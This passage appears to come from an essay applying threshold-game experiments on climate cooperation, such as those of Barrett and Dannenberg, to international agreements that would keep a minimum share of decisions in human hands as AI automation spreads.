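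Governments could still pick an exact number, as they did with 2°C. That would make the rule clear, but the point at which the danger begins would remain uncertain. When everyone knows the real threshold, a country that falls short brings disaster on itself, which Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes as nature enforcing the agreement. Nothing happens to a country that lets the share of its decisions made by humans slip from 60% to 59%, so other countries would have to penalize it. In the 2012 game with the widest range, a fine of more than €0.80 for each missing chip would have made an expensive chip worth buying.

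Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties of this kind, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. They also mention technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them, such as those for oil tankers. Something similar might work for AI. If enough governments required the same record of who made each decision and who checked it, software companies would probably build the record into everything they sold.

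Theory predicted that the students facing an uncertain threshold would buy no chips, but their most common choice in 2012 was ten, the full number available at the cheap price. If governments behave the same way, vague warnings about lost influence will lead them to adopt measures that require little sacrifice, such as publishing indicators and holding reviews, and to avoid more demanding ones, such as floors that slow automation. Hurlstone and colleagues cite work showing that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, so the warnings are probably worth making.

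Barrett and Dannenberg think their results fit the climate negotiations, in which countries pledged less than their agreed goal required. The fit is suggestive, but countries also had other reasons to delay, including the price of clean energy and the influence of oil producers. The students played for a few euros, had equal resources and could not punish one another. Governments can impose sanctions and deal with each other for decades, which should make cooperation easier for them than for the students. But their unequal positions should make it harder, since the United States and China would give up much more than Barbados by slowing automation.

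The experiment was also easier than the real problem because the students could count the chips, and at the end of the game they learned where the threshold was and whether they had crossed it. A country would have only disputed indicators, and its institutions might still be paying benefits on time and holding elections after it had crossed the point of no return.
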